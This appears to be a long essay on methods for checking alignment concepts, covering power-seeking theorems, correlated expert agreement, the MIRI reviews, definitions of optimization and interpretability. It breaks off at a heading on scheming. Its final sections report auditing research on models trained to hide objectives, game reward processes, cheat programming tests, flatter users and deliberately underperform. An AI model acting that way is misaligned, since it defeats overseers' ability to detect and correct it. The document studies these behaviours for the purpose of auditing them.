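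Thorstad also objects that systems do not get their values by shuffling. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list of possibilities does not make them more likely to commit one. Upbringing shapes what people value, as training shapes what AI systems value. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about how well training will work, and many alignment researchers would disagree. But either prediction requires some account of training, which the original model lacks.

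Another objection is that the theorems use "power" to mean being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted only to help people would seek power in this sense, so the theorems alone can't show that an agent would try to take power away from humanity.

In an online exchange, the researcher Richard Ngo argued to Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo said the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with enormous amounts of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner answered that researchers have to start with simplified models, as physicists might treat a cow as a sphere. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring this advice had been a serious error that made the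 research much less useful.

Turner also came to think that the first paper badly confused reward with what a trained system aims at. Developers use reward to adjust a system during training, but the trained system need not pursue reward. The sequel drops the assumption of optimality. Its results apply to many kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing some parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner thought these results were more likely to apply to realistic training, though the sequel still contained the mistake about reward to a lesser degree.

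While criticizing the work, Turner still found the theory beautiful and thought it was informative about systems that make plans according to what they care about. The theorems may be beautiful, correct and worth knowing, and still be a poor guide to the systems people train. The objections don't rule out that trained systems will seek power, but they mean that anyone who expects this needs other evidence.

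### Why formalizing is still worth trying

One could object that all this makes researchers too comfortable with vagueness. A reader of Shimi's warning argued that someone who is no longer confused about a concept should be able to formalize it with little further effort, and that being unable to is a sign of remaining confusion. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar test, which is whether one understands a property well enough to write a program that has it. The program need not be useful, because its purpose is to check whether one's understanding is as good as it seems. On this view, some formal work that looks premature is a way for researchers to check their own ideas.

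Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. A philosopher begins a question about ethics by saying that Alice and Bob both want an apple. A researcher trying to put this into code asks what wanting is, and the philosopher suggests a utility function. The researcher asks what its inputs are, and learns that they are variables in Alice's and Bob's models of the world. That leaves the question of what makes a variable in Alice's model refer to the actual apple rather than to a pattern in her sensory input. This question was hidden in the philosopher's simple sentence, and it is much like Soares's question about what it takes to reason about the real world.

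One reader thought this researcher was being pedantic, since a programmer could label the apple with its owner's name and have Alice prefer the label "Alice". That would be enough for a puzzle about sharing fairly, but not for building a machine meant to pursue real apples rather than convincing pictures of them.

*Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, a survey of mathematical practice, notes that mathematicians often make finding the right definition a research goal and can count success as a significant advance in knowledge. A formal definition can gain support from exact relationships with other concepts that a looser account would not allow. Wentworth's example is force, which one can measure by how far a spring stretches. People trust the concept in new situations largely because experiments keep finding that force equals mass times acceleration. A definition of agency with similarly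 reliable connections to other concepts would deserve much more confidence than one that merely looked right.

Both sides can be right. If a clear concept can always be formalized, then failing to formalize an idea is evidence that it is still unclear. But formalizing an idea doesn't guarantee that it is clear, since people can write exact definitions of the wrong thing. Shimi accepted that a completely clarified concept should be expressible as a mathematical model, but added that many useful ideas in alignment, such as deception, had not reached that stage. Researchers can make progress on such ideas, and use them for some purposes, before they know how to formalize them.

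Shimi expected the warning to do harm if the wrong people followed it. Researchers trained in mathematics or computer science may feel they are doing real work only when they are writing equations, and need a reason to return to the informal idea. People from philosophy and most social sciences may already distrust equations, and Shimi advised them to build more mathematical models. Background is only a rough guide to which advice someone needs, and their recent work is probably a better one. Someone who has spent a month proving things about a definition should test it on a use they have neglected. If they have spent the month rewording the definition, they should build a small model, even a crude one with four states, and see which questions they have to answer to build it.

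## Weighing agreement among colleagues

After checking an idea alone, a researcher will usually show it to colleagues, and feel much more confident if several say it makes sense. Whether that confidence is reasonable depends on how they came to agree. People who work on alignment concepts often read the same forum, learned the subject from the same essays and talk to one another every week. If an essay misled one of them, it may well have misled the others.

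### Many people repeating one source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people allow for this. In their first experiment, 240 people read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one predicting that it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

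Compared with one article on each side, ratings were 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The difference between 15 and 13 could easily be due to chance. People were good at recognizing which experts the articles had cited, so they had not just overlooked the repetition. Four more experiments, each with 240 new people, varied the materials and the order of the questions.

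| What people read | Extra confidence with four separate sources | Extra confidence with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles about the economy, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| The same kind of articles, counting only people who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
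| News articles about a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a researcher who already knows that repetition is not confirmation. Half of the participants in that experiment said beforehand that they would find separate sources more believable, but their later ratings did not clearly reflect this. With only about 40 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Yousif and colleagues also found some discounting of the repeated source in the third experiment when they excluded the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

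People did much better with the bear, where each source was a student who had or had not seen it. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for questions that nobody can settle by looking. Judging whether a definition captures what matters about agency is much more like making an economic forecast than reporting a bear sighting.

The participants' judgment is partly defensible, since they may have assumed that four writers chose the same expert because that expert was the most convincing. Similarly, colleagues who learned an argument from the same essay can still add evidence if each of them checked it. A researcher should ask colleagues where they first met the idea and what they did to test it. Someone who spent a day looking for a counterexample provides more evidence than someone who read the essay and liked it.

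### How many independent judges ten colleagues are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose *n* colleagues each estimate how good an idea is, and their errors are equally large on average. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two colleagues, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

If one colleague's error has variance *v*, the error of the group's average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judges would have an error variance of *v*/*m*. These are equal when

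*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent judges. Asking more colleagues of the same kind hardly helps, because a hundred are equivalent to only about 1.7. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are independent of theirs would raise the ten colleagues' total to about 2.6.

Treating colleagues' approvals as independent when they are not can greatly change a conclusion. Suppose a new account of agency has a 5% chance of being right, and a colleague is three times as likely to approve of it if it is right than if it is wrong. Ten independent approvals would each triple the odds, raising the chance to more than 99.9%. If the ten approvals are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, they multiply the odds by less than six, and the chance rises to about 23%.

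The correlation that matters is between people's errors. Colleagues who agree because an idea is obviously right are not doing anything wrong. The 0.6 is only an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation among alignment researchers, and their agreement on a single question isn't enough to calculate it. A group could roughly estimate it by listing concepts it has since abandoned and counting how many members once accepted each one. If nearly everyone accepted the same bad concepts, the correlation is high.

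### Borrowed understanding

Colleagues can also make one another more confident without passing on any reasons. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, asked people to rate how well they understood made-up natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain (Brown University, 2016). Nobody received an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher if they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon than if they had read that scientists did not yet understand it.

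The effect was small, and most people recognized that they understood very little. But it appeared in all four experiments, and Fullerton, Sloman and Chan report the same pattern in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so it seems to depend on believing that one could get the explanation.

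Members of a small research group nearly always believe they can get an idea explained, because the person who supposedly understands it works down the hall or answers messages within the hour. Suppose Ana feels that she understands a new account of corrigibility partly because Ben seems to, and Ben feels the same partly because of Ana. If asked whether the account is clear, both will honestly say yes, but each answer will be based partly on the other's apparent understanding. Shared vocabulary can strengthen the feeling, since people think a label explains more if their community commonly uses it.

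### Thinking that one has been understood

A colleague who says "that makes sense" may have understood a different idea from the one the researcher meant. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked 40 speakers to read ambiguous sentences to a listener while trying to convey a particular meaning. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have had the gun. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, when they had understood 61%.

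Speakers failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings, but they wrongly suspected a misunderstanding in only 12% of the sentences that listeners had understood. (The university's news report, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, which does not fit the other figures.) Listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so speakers could learn little from how sure listeners seemed.

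Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people, who knew which meaning each speaker intended. These people estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the sentences, slightly fewer than they actually had. So knowing the intended meaning was not the only thing that made speakers overconfident. Keysar thinks that speakers are too busy speaking to notice how unclear they are, and that they give themselves credit for pauses and stresses that listeners may not catch. If so, a third person who knows what a researcher means may judge better than the researcher whether a talk got it across.

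People overestimate how well they communicate even more with those they know well. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had 24 couples, married for 14 years on average, say phrases such as "What have you been up to?" with one of four meanings in mind. Each speaker said ten phrases to their spouse and to another couple, and all the listeners tried to pick the intended meaning. Speakers expected their spouses to do better than the strangers, but spouses and strangers did about equally well. In a similar study, friends did slightly better than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

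The same research team also had listeners move objects on a set of shelves at a partner's request. The listener could see some objects that the partner could not. For example, the partner might say "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, when the listener could also see a toy mouse hidden from the partner. Listeners picked up the hidden object in 24% of such trials when the partner was a friend and in 15% when the partner was a stranger. They were equally likely to look at the hidden object first with friends and strangers, but they corrected themselves less well with friends.

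These experiments used deliberately ambiguous phrases that speakers could not reword, whereas researchers can ask each other questions for months. Savitsky and colleagues accept that people who share a narrow task, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may communicate very well within it. They expect trouble when such people move to an unfamiliar subject and assume that they still share a point of view. Two colleagues who have discussed chess programs for years may therefore be right to trust each other's use of "goal" in that context, but wrong to trust it when they start talking about language models.

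A shared vocabulary can have a similar effect on people who have never met. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, played recordings to native Italian speakers and gave them written translations, so they only had to guess what the speaker meant. With Spanish speakers, they guessed right 40% of the time and thought they were right 80% of the time. With speakers of a Chinese dialect, they were right 26% of the time, about chance, and thought they were right 54% of the time. The Italians understood the Spanish speakers better but overestimated their understanding by more. Alignment researchers from neighboring schools, who use many of the same words in slightly different ways, could easily overestimate how well they understand each other.

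### Why the field may not correct these errors

Soares argues that without a mature science of how AI systems work, no institution can reliably tell real solutions to alignment from fake ones. If so, funders, journals and regulators can't be relied on to pick out the ideas that deserve agreement until that science exists. If governments halted AI development, for example, officials would have to decide which teams could go on. They could listen to the consensus among several teams if each could write programs by hand that do what parts of a trained network do, and could predict the network's strange failures before anyone had seen them, because each team would have shown that it understood something.

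Soares expects officials to face a very different situation. One team would point out that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its tests show the model can't deceive people yet, and another that it has its AI systems report on each other. Officials would have no established theory for comparing these claims. The people most eager to continue would have money and status, and officials would find it hard to keep refusing them without being able to say what was missing.

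This may be too pessimistic, because officials who can't judge a theory can still demand the kind of demonstrations Soares describes. The argument also counts against trusting insiders, because if nobody has the science needed to tell real solutions from fake ones, neither do the members of a research group. Their confidence in their own concepts is then not much better evidence than an official's doubts.

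Wentworth blames the way researchers choose problems, which he calls streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make visible progress, and that progress attracts money and newcomers whether or not making AI safe requires solving those problems. An account of agency that steadily produces theorems will keep its supporters, while one that mainly shows how hard the question is will probably lose them.

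This kind of selection can produce agreement on its own. Suppose a hundred people look into an approach, ten find it convincing, and the other ninety work on something else. A year later, everyone who works on the approach thinks it is promising. A newcomer who asks around will hear from those ten but not from the ninety who were unconvinced.

In a discussion of this problem, one researcher said that people seldom deny the difficulties pointed out in their work, but answer that it may still be a useful part of a larger solution. The researcher replied that fitting into a solution nobody has described is itself a demanding requirement, and that most people have done nothing to meet it. Another participant partly defended streetlighting (working on problems because they are tractable) as a reasonable way to run a large, immature science, and expected it to solve alignment eventually, but not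 soon enough.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's research

In 2016, while considering a large grant to MIRI, the funder Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether outsiders would agree with MIRI's view of its own conceptual work. MIRI sent it five recent results for review. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements without the computing power to settle them. The fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

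Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers of MIRI's results. It also used four of its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and a staff member spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda. It asked the outside reviewers to judge how sound, new, difficult and significant the results were as research on reasoning, and the advisers to judge whether the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of them would reduce the risks from AI. No outside reviewer assessed one result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

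Most of the reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the paper on self-reference the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. But it called its view of the agenda's potential especially tentative, because so few people were clearly qualified to judge the agenda.

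In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the reviewers' criticisms. Soares agreed that neither of two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own, but said that combining them had led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) therefore remained more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

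Before the reviews, Soares had also written down predictions, which for one of the papers were 60% that an outside reviewer would be lukewarm, 20% that they would like it and 20% that they would dislike it. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, since they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If reviewers really were equally likely to be unimpressed either way, their reaction was not evidence about MIRI's progress, and wouldn't have been even if they had praised the work.

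Soares had written that serious technical flaws would be quite surprising, but an outside reviewer then found several gaps in the proof of a paper's main result. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a MIRI researcher published clarifications to fill the gaps. The reviewer had suspected that the proof was fixable, so the gaps did not refute the result. Still, the episode shows that outsiders could check the mathematics and notice problems MIRI had missed.

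The reviews provide much weaker evidence about relevance. The four advisers had recently written a paper on AI safety together, and they discussed MIRI's work at a day-long meeting before the decision. The formula for correlated judges applies to critics as much as to supporters, so four skeptical advisers may have provided less evidence than two independent ones. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. But Christiano had also worked with MIRI, and in a small field the people who know enough to judge an idea have often helped to develop it.

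A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. A major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better grounds for thinking MIRI's work might be extremely valuable. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier verdict, though one enthusiastic review doesn't show that it was wrong.

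None of this shows whether MIRI's concepts were confused. The reviewers read papers and gave their opinions, but nobody asked them to try using the ideas. They also had to judge how hard the results would be for someone else to obtain. Yudkowsky had written before the reviews that ideas useful for safety would probably have simple cores that look easy in hindsight. If he was right, asking about difficulty could make a good concept look worse than it was.

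### Giving the idea to an outsider

A more direct check is to have someone outside the group that developed the idea reconstruct it and use it, working only from a written description. The researcher should not give a talk or answer questions, because in conversation an author can fill gaps in the document without noticing. The researcher should also avoid mentioning who already likes the idea.

The researcher needs to prepare a set of cases beforehand and record what they think the idea implies about each. The outsider reads the document, puts it away, and writes down the idea in their own words. They then work through the cases, giving an answer and a reason for each, and mark every point where they had to guess. The researcher compares these answers with their own. The cases can be ones the researcher has already thought about, since the question is whether the idea can be conveyed to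 another person.

Suppose the researcher who devised the framework that divides AI systems into "steering" and "supporting" parts sends a two-page description of it to two outsiders. Both rate their understanding at 6 out of 7. But when each classifies the same ten parts, they agree on only six, and two people tossing coins would agree on five on average. They disagree, for example, about whether a system's memory is steering or supporting. Colleagues who used the framework had probably been relying on the researcher to settle the difficult cases.

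Agreement on the answers can also mislead. With ten yes-or-no cases, someone who guesses will get at least seven right about 17% of the time, and at least nine right about 1% of the time. Common sense may also be enough to get the cases right. Giving the same cases to another outsider who has not read the document helps check for this. If that person also gets nine right, the idea may have added nothing.

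No experiments seem to have tested how well this check works for alignment concepts. The studies of communication support parts of it, such as ignoring how confident the outsider feels and keeping the author out of the room. Like writing out a mechanism, the check will not catch an idea that is clear and easy to apply but false. It can also reject a good idea because the document is badly written. The researcher can then rewrite the document and try a new reader, but if three careful rewrites fail with three capable readers, the writing is probably not the only problem.

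### Whether outsiders know enough to judge

The objection that outsiders don't have the background for this has some force. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), two of the internal reviewers of the paper on self-reference admitted that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

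But that reviewer was an outsider too. They found the paper exceptionally well written and had no doubt that others with a background in proof-checking software could build on it, even without knowing the methods it used. A researcher should look for a reader like this, who knows the subject but is outside the group. For a definition of agency based on probability theory, that might be a statistician who has never read an alignment forum.

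An outsider can be worth asking even if they are a worse judge than a colleague. Suppose the variance of an outsider's errors is four times that of a colleague's, but the errors are independent of the group's. In the earlier calculation, adding this person to the ten colleagues is equivalent to adding 0.25 of an independent judge, provided the researcher gives their opinion less weight. Adding ninety more colleagues is equivalent to adding less than 0.1. The outsider's opinion doesn't help if they know so little that their answers are no better than chance, or if the researcher has chosen them because they are likely to agree.

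The researcher can also limit their questions to what each person is able to judge. A statistician can say whether a conclusion follows from a definition, whether two people applying the definition get the same answer, and where a step is missing. But the statistician may not know whether the definition matters for preventing an AI takeover, and the researcher should not treat their opinion about that as part of the result. Someone who knows alignment well and has a record of disagreeing with the group is a better person to ask about that.

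Some ideas take a long time to learn. Soares, for example, found it very hard to pass on the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. For these ideas, the researcher can give the outsider weeks instead of hours, suggest background reading from outside the group, and list every question the researcher has to answer, to see what the document leaves out. If the outsider needs a year of conversations with the researcher before they can use the idea, they have become another colleague, and the researcher will have to test the idea on someone else.

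## Applying the idea to cases it was not built for

A researcher who gives an idea to an outsider can use familiar cases. To test whether the idea works more widely, the researcher has to write down what it implies about new cases before looking at them. This is the most demanding check, and it can expose false ideas that pass the others.

The order matters because people who already know a result can nearly always explain it, as Trout's lunchtime trick shows. Looking may mean running an experiment or finding out a fact. If the claim is purely conceptual, the researcher may only be able to imagine a case and judge it. That is weaker evidence, but it can still show that a definition is wrong.

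### Bottle caps and livers

In 2018, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan worried that programmers might create an optimizer without realizing it, for example by training a network that turns out to do its own searching. He wanted a definition of optimization that would let someone detect this by reading the program before running it.

People often define optimization by its effects. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* criticizes definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A chess program fits this well, since it wins far more often than it would with random moves. But a bottle also keeps its water far longer with its cap on, so by this definition the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed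 to keep water in.

Filan did not find this example conclusive, because Yudkowsky's version of the definition excludes anything that is easier to describe in some other way, and a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan's second example, the liver, avoids this objection because a liver is complicated to describe. Without one, Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make Filan much richer. So by the definition, the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance.

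A later post by Filan, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes an optimizer that the definition misses. Suppose Filan is trying hard to win a game of Go, and Shin Jinseo, a famous master, is ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. Filan might have a 70% chance of winning and Shin a 95% chance (invented numbers). Removing Filan would make a win more likely, so by the definition Filan is not optimizing for a win, despite trying hard to get one.

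A reader replied that Filan may be optimizing for a different goal, such as winning without help. The reader also suggested allowing only simple goals, since otherwise any behavior could be explained this way.

A definition of "optimizer" that includes bottle caps would be useless for Filan's purpose of finding systems that might steer the world somewhere unwelcome, even though we can use the word that way if we like. If someone drills a hole in a bottle cap, the cap will not look for another way to keep the water in, and the definition would put it in the same class as a system that would. A counterexample is most useful when it shows that a definition fails to serve its purpose like this, rather than only conflicting with how people use a word.

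### Building and breaking

Filan's readers proposed several repairs. One suggested that the cap and the liver are not optimizers but come from optimizers, since a designer wanted the water to stay in and evolution favored bodies that work. Filan answered that, by this reader's definition, the earth's crust would come from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader suggested that an optimizer must sense something, have at least two options, and connect the two in a way that tends to raise the quantity being optimized. This definition excludes the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver, which senses blood but not bank accounts. It may include bubbles in boiling water, if we say they could move another way.

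A third suggestion was to look at the range of circumstances a system can cope with. A superintelligent bottle cap would stay on the bottle whatever anyone did to it, while an ordinary one stays on only in a few situations. With this suggestion, a researcher at least knows what to try next. In a later review of the original post, Filan still knew of no definition that avoided the counterexamples and could be applied by examining how a system works.

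Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example in conversation with Filan, describes a way to organize this kind of exchange in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). A Builder makes proposals, and a Breaker looks for cases where they fail. One researcher can play both parts. Demski borrowed the method from a document on getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

The Builder has to argue for a proposal from stated assumptions that are as few and as plausible as possible. The Breaker can attack an assumption by describing a plausible case in which it is false, or show that the argument is missing a step by describing a case that satisfies every assumption but still turns out badly. The Builder then changes the proposal or adds an assumption that rules the case out, and the two start again. Because the assumptions are in writing, the Builder can't say afterwards that the idea was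 never meant to cover such a case.

Suppose the Builder proposes to make a system honest by rewarding answers that human judges consider honest. The Breaker describes a system that has learned to give whatever answers the judges will reward. As long as the judges make no mistakes, this system would get the same rewards as an honest one, so the Builder can't tell the two apart by their rewards alone. The Breaker isn't predicting that training will produce such a system, though Demski thinks readers often mistake this kind of objection for a confident prediction. To answer the objection, the Builder needs a further assumption about which of the two systems training is likely to produce.

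Demski regards the game as cooperative. A good counterexample rules out a family of similar proposals, and if the Breaker can find only small technical faults, the proposal is probably worth developing. If terms such as "optimization" or "values" keep coming up in the arguments and nobody can say exactly what they cover, researchers also have a reason to clarify those terms first.

One reader objected that researchers who keep giving way to speculative dangers can end up with contorted proposals and lose touch with the real problem. They may abandon a simple approach because of a counterexample that an experiment would have shown to be unlikely. For example, whether a system trained to approach diamonds will come to value diamonds or its reward depends on details of training that researchers can study now. Demski answered that the Builder is free to argue that a counterexample is unlikely,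 and that researchers can return to an approach they had set aside. Both the objection and the answer seem right. The rules allow the Builder's argument, but people who enjoy finding counterexamples may forget to ask how likely they are.

### What had Yudkowsky's theory predicted?

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed at length in writing whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks that any system able to solve many new and difficult problems will choose its actions by their expected results, roughly as expected utility theory describes. This is a large part of why he expects attempts at alignment to fail. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory.

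Yudkowsky first mentioned the Apollo program. Evolution shaped humans to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the moon, which suggests that the ability to plan for results extends far beyond the conditions that produced it. Ngo replied that this was evidence for the theory in general, but the question was about predictions.

Yudkowsky answered that there were few, because common sense already covered what the theory implies. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Yudkowsky compared this to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but if evolution had not shaped our minds, we might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

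Yudkowsky made one prediction. A large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and divide limited resources between plans using roughly the product of these weights. Ngo pointed out that this prediction had not succeeded yet. AI systems now solve many new problems, so the prediction may be testable, but "tend to" and "roughly" would need exact meanings first.

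Yudkowsky's best argument is that everyone has to reason from the same few examples. The only general problem solvers available to study in 2021 were natural selection and humans, and we had already seen what both do. Someone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still have expectations about AI, based on some other, unstated theory that has predicted no more. Yudkowsky also claimed to allow for the weakness of the evidence, and would have spoken with far more confidence about a question of thermodynamics.

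In a discussion after the conversation appeared, Yudkowsky added that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, so we can judge it by its predictions, such as the one that led astronomers to Neptune. Calculus is a tool, so we ask instead whether the movements of the planets fit the way Newton used it. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should likewise ask why we would expect AI systems to resemble the abstraction.

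Ngo's best argument is that people have often overestimated how strongly the facts they already knew supported a beautiful theory. Predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this, because a flexible theory can be made to fit any result. Someone who sees advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism could count even human extinction as confirmation that capitalism is becoming more destructive. Ngo accepted that expected utility theory is exact in certain artificial settings. Outside them it might be only a suggestive metaphor, and successful predictions would help outsiders judge whether it is more than that. Yudkowsky might be right to trust his intuition even if other people have no reason to share it.

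Yudkowsky gives some weight to advance predictions too. In another discussion with Ngo from the same series, he counts the abilities of the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of them.

Ngo seems to have the better argument about what other people should believe, though a lack of new predictions does not show that a theory is false. The regulation example is a real prediction and nearly always succeeds, but a person who has never heard of expected utility would make it too. Its success gives us no reason to prefer the theory to common sense, and we can't use common sense to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

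Wentworth later suggested a prediction that common sense does not make so readily. Bacteria use chemical reactions to turn some substances into others. If they use their resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign each substance a value so that bacteria suppress any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into B by spending a unit of energy, and can turn B back into A without recovering the energy. If both reactions run at once, the first requires

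value of A + value of energy ≤ value of B,

and the second requires

value of B ≤ value of A.

Together these imply that energy is worth nothing to the bacterium, which is absurd because the bacterium needs energy. So it should suppress at least one of the reactions. This is fairly obvious with two substances, but the same calculation applies to networks of hundreds of reactions, where the answer isn't obvious.

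Wentworth had not looked up whether this is true. If biologists found an exception, Wentworth would expect the apparent waste to prove useful, and would count it as a major strike against the theory if they looked for a use and found none. This fallback is reasonable but needs a limit, because one can always say that the biologists have not looked hard enough. Ngo found the example very useful. Even if the prediction held completely, it would mainly support the theory for living things, and we would still need a reason to expect the same of trained networks.

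Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had admitted one mistake in forecasting. In 2008 he had argued that AI could become extremely powerful by improving itself, but had not considered how far researchers would get first by using more computing power. He thought the argument was still correct about self-improvement, but that other things had happened sooner. Ngo answered that such an argument becomes wrong if it depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else will make its subject less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should learn to state that assumption explicitly.

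### Known answers in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Unlike people who study the concept of agency, they can sometimes check their answers, because they can build a network whose contents they already know. They have repeatedly found that convincing interpretations were wrong.

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple theme, but the apparent theme could change when the sentences came from a different collection of texts. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with interventions, which usually count as stronger evidence. Changing part of a network's activity can alter its output as one would expect if that part carried a certain piece of information, but the change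 may work by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

More recent work concerns sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that learn to rewrite the activity inside a model as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers typically have a language model describe each feature based on the text that activates it, then score the description by how well it helps a language model tell which words activate the feature.

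High interpretability scores do not by themselves show that researchers have found concepts the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned numbers in several language models with random ones. The randomized models had learned nothing, but in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models. The scores were most similar in the larger models. The scoring method could detect some failures, since scores fell to about chance when the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

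One possible explanation is that a random network preserves structure that is already in the text. For example, "serendipitous" is a rare word, so a feature that responds to it will be easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues had expected trained and random networks to differ in how abstract their features were, and they found some support for this. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on single words, while features in random models did not change in this way. Features in trained models may still be meaningful, but a high average score could reflect either what the network learned or the structure of the text, so researchers have to measure something that can distinguish between the two.

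Auditing games come closer to an exam. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other people try to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded the model. In another game that year, auditors who could only talk to the models and observe their outputs failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

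People can't play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any of them was right.

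| What the agent could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, and summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a helper that writes the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
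| Conversation, and a helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The honesty tool did harm because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other tools produced good clues that the agent misinterpreted. One model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar problem. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only for the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

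These results concern a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so we can't infer from them how often human researchers make such mistakes. But they show that a tool can provide relevant evidence without leading its user to the right conclusion. Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, where most tools did worse than ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could create false confidence. They also note that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

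### Scheming and the apes who seemed to talk

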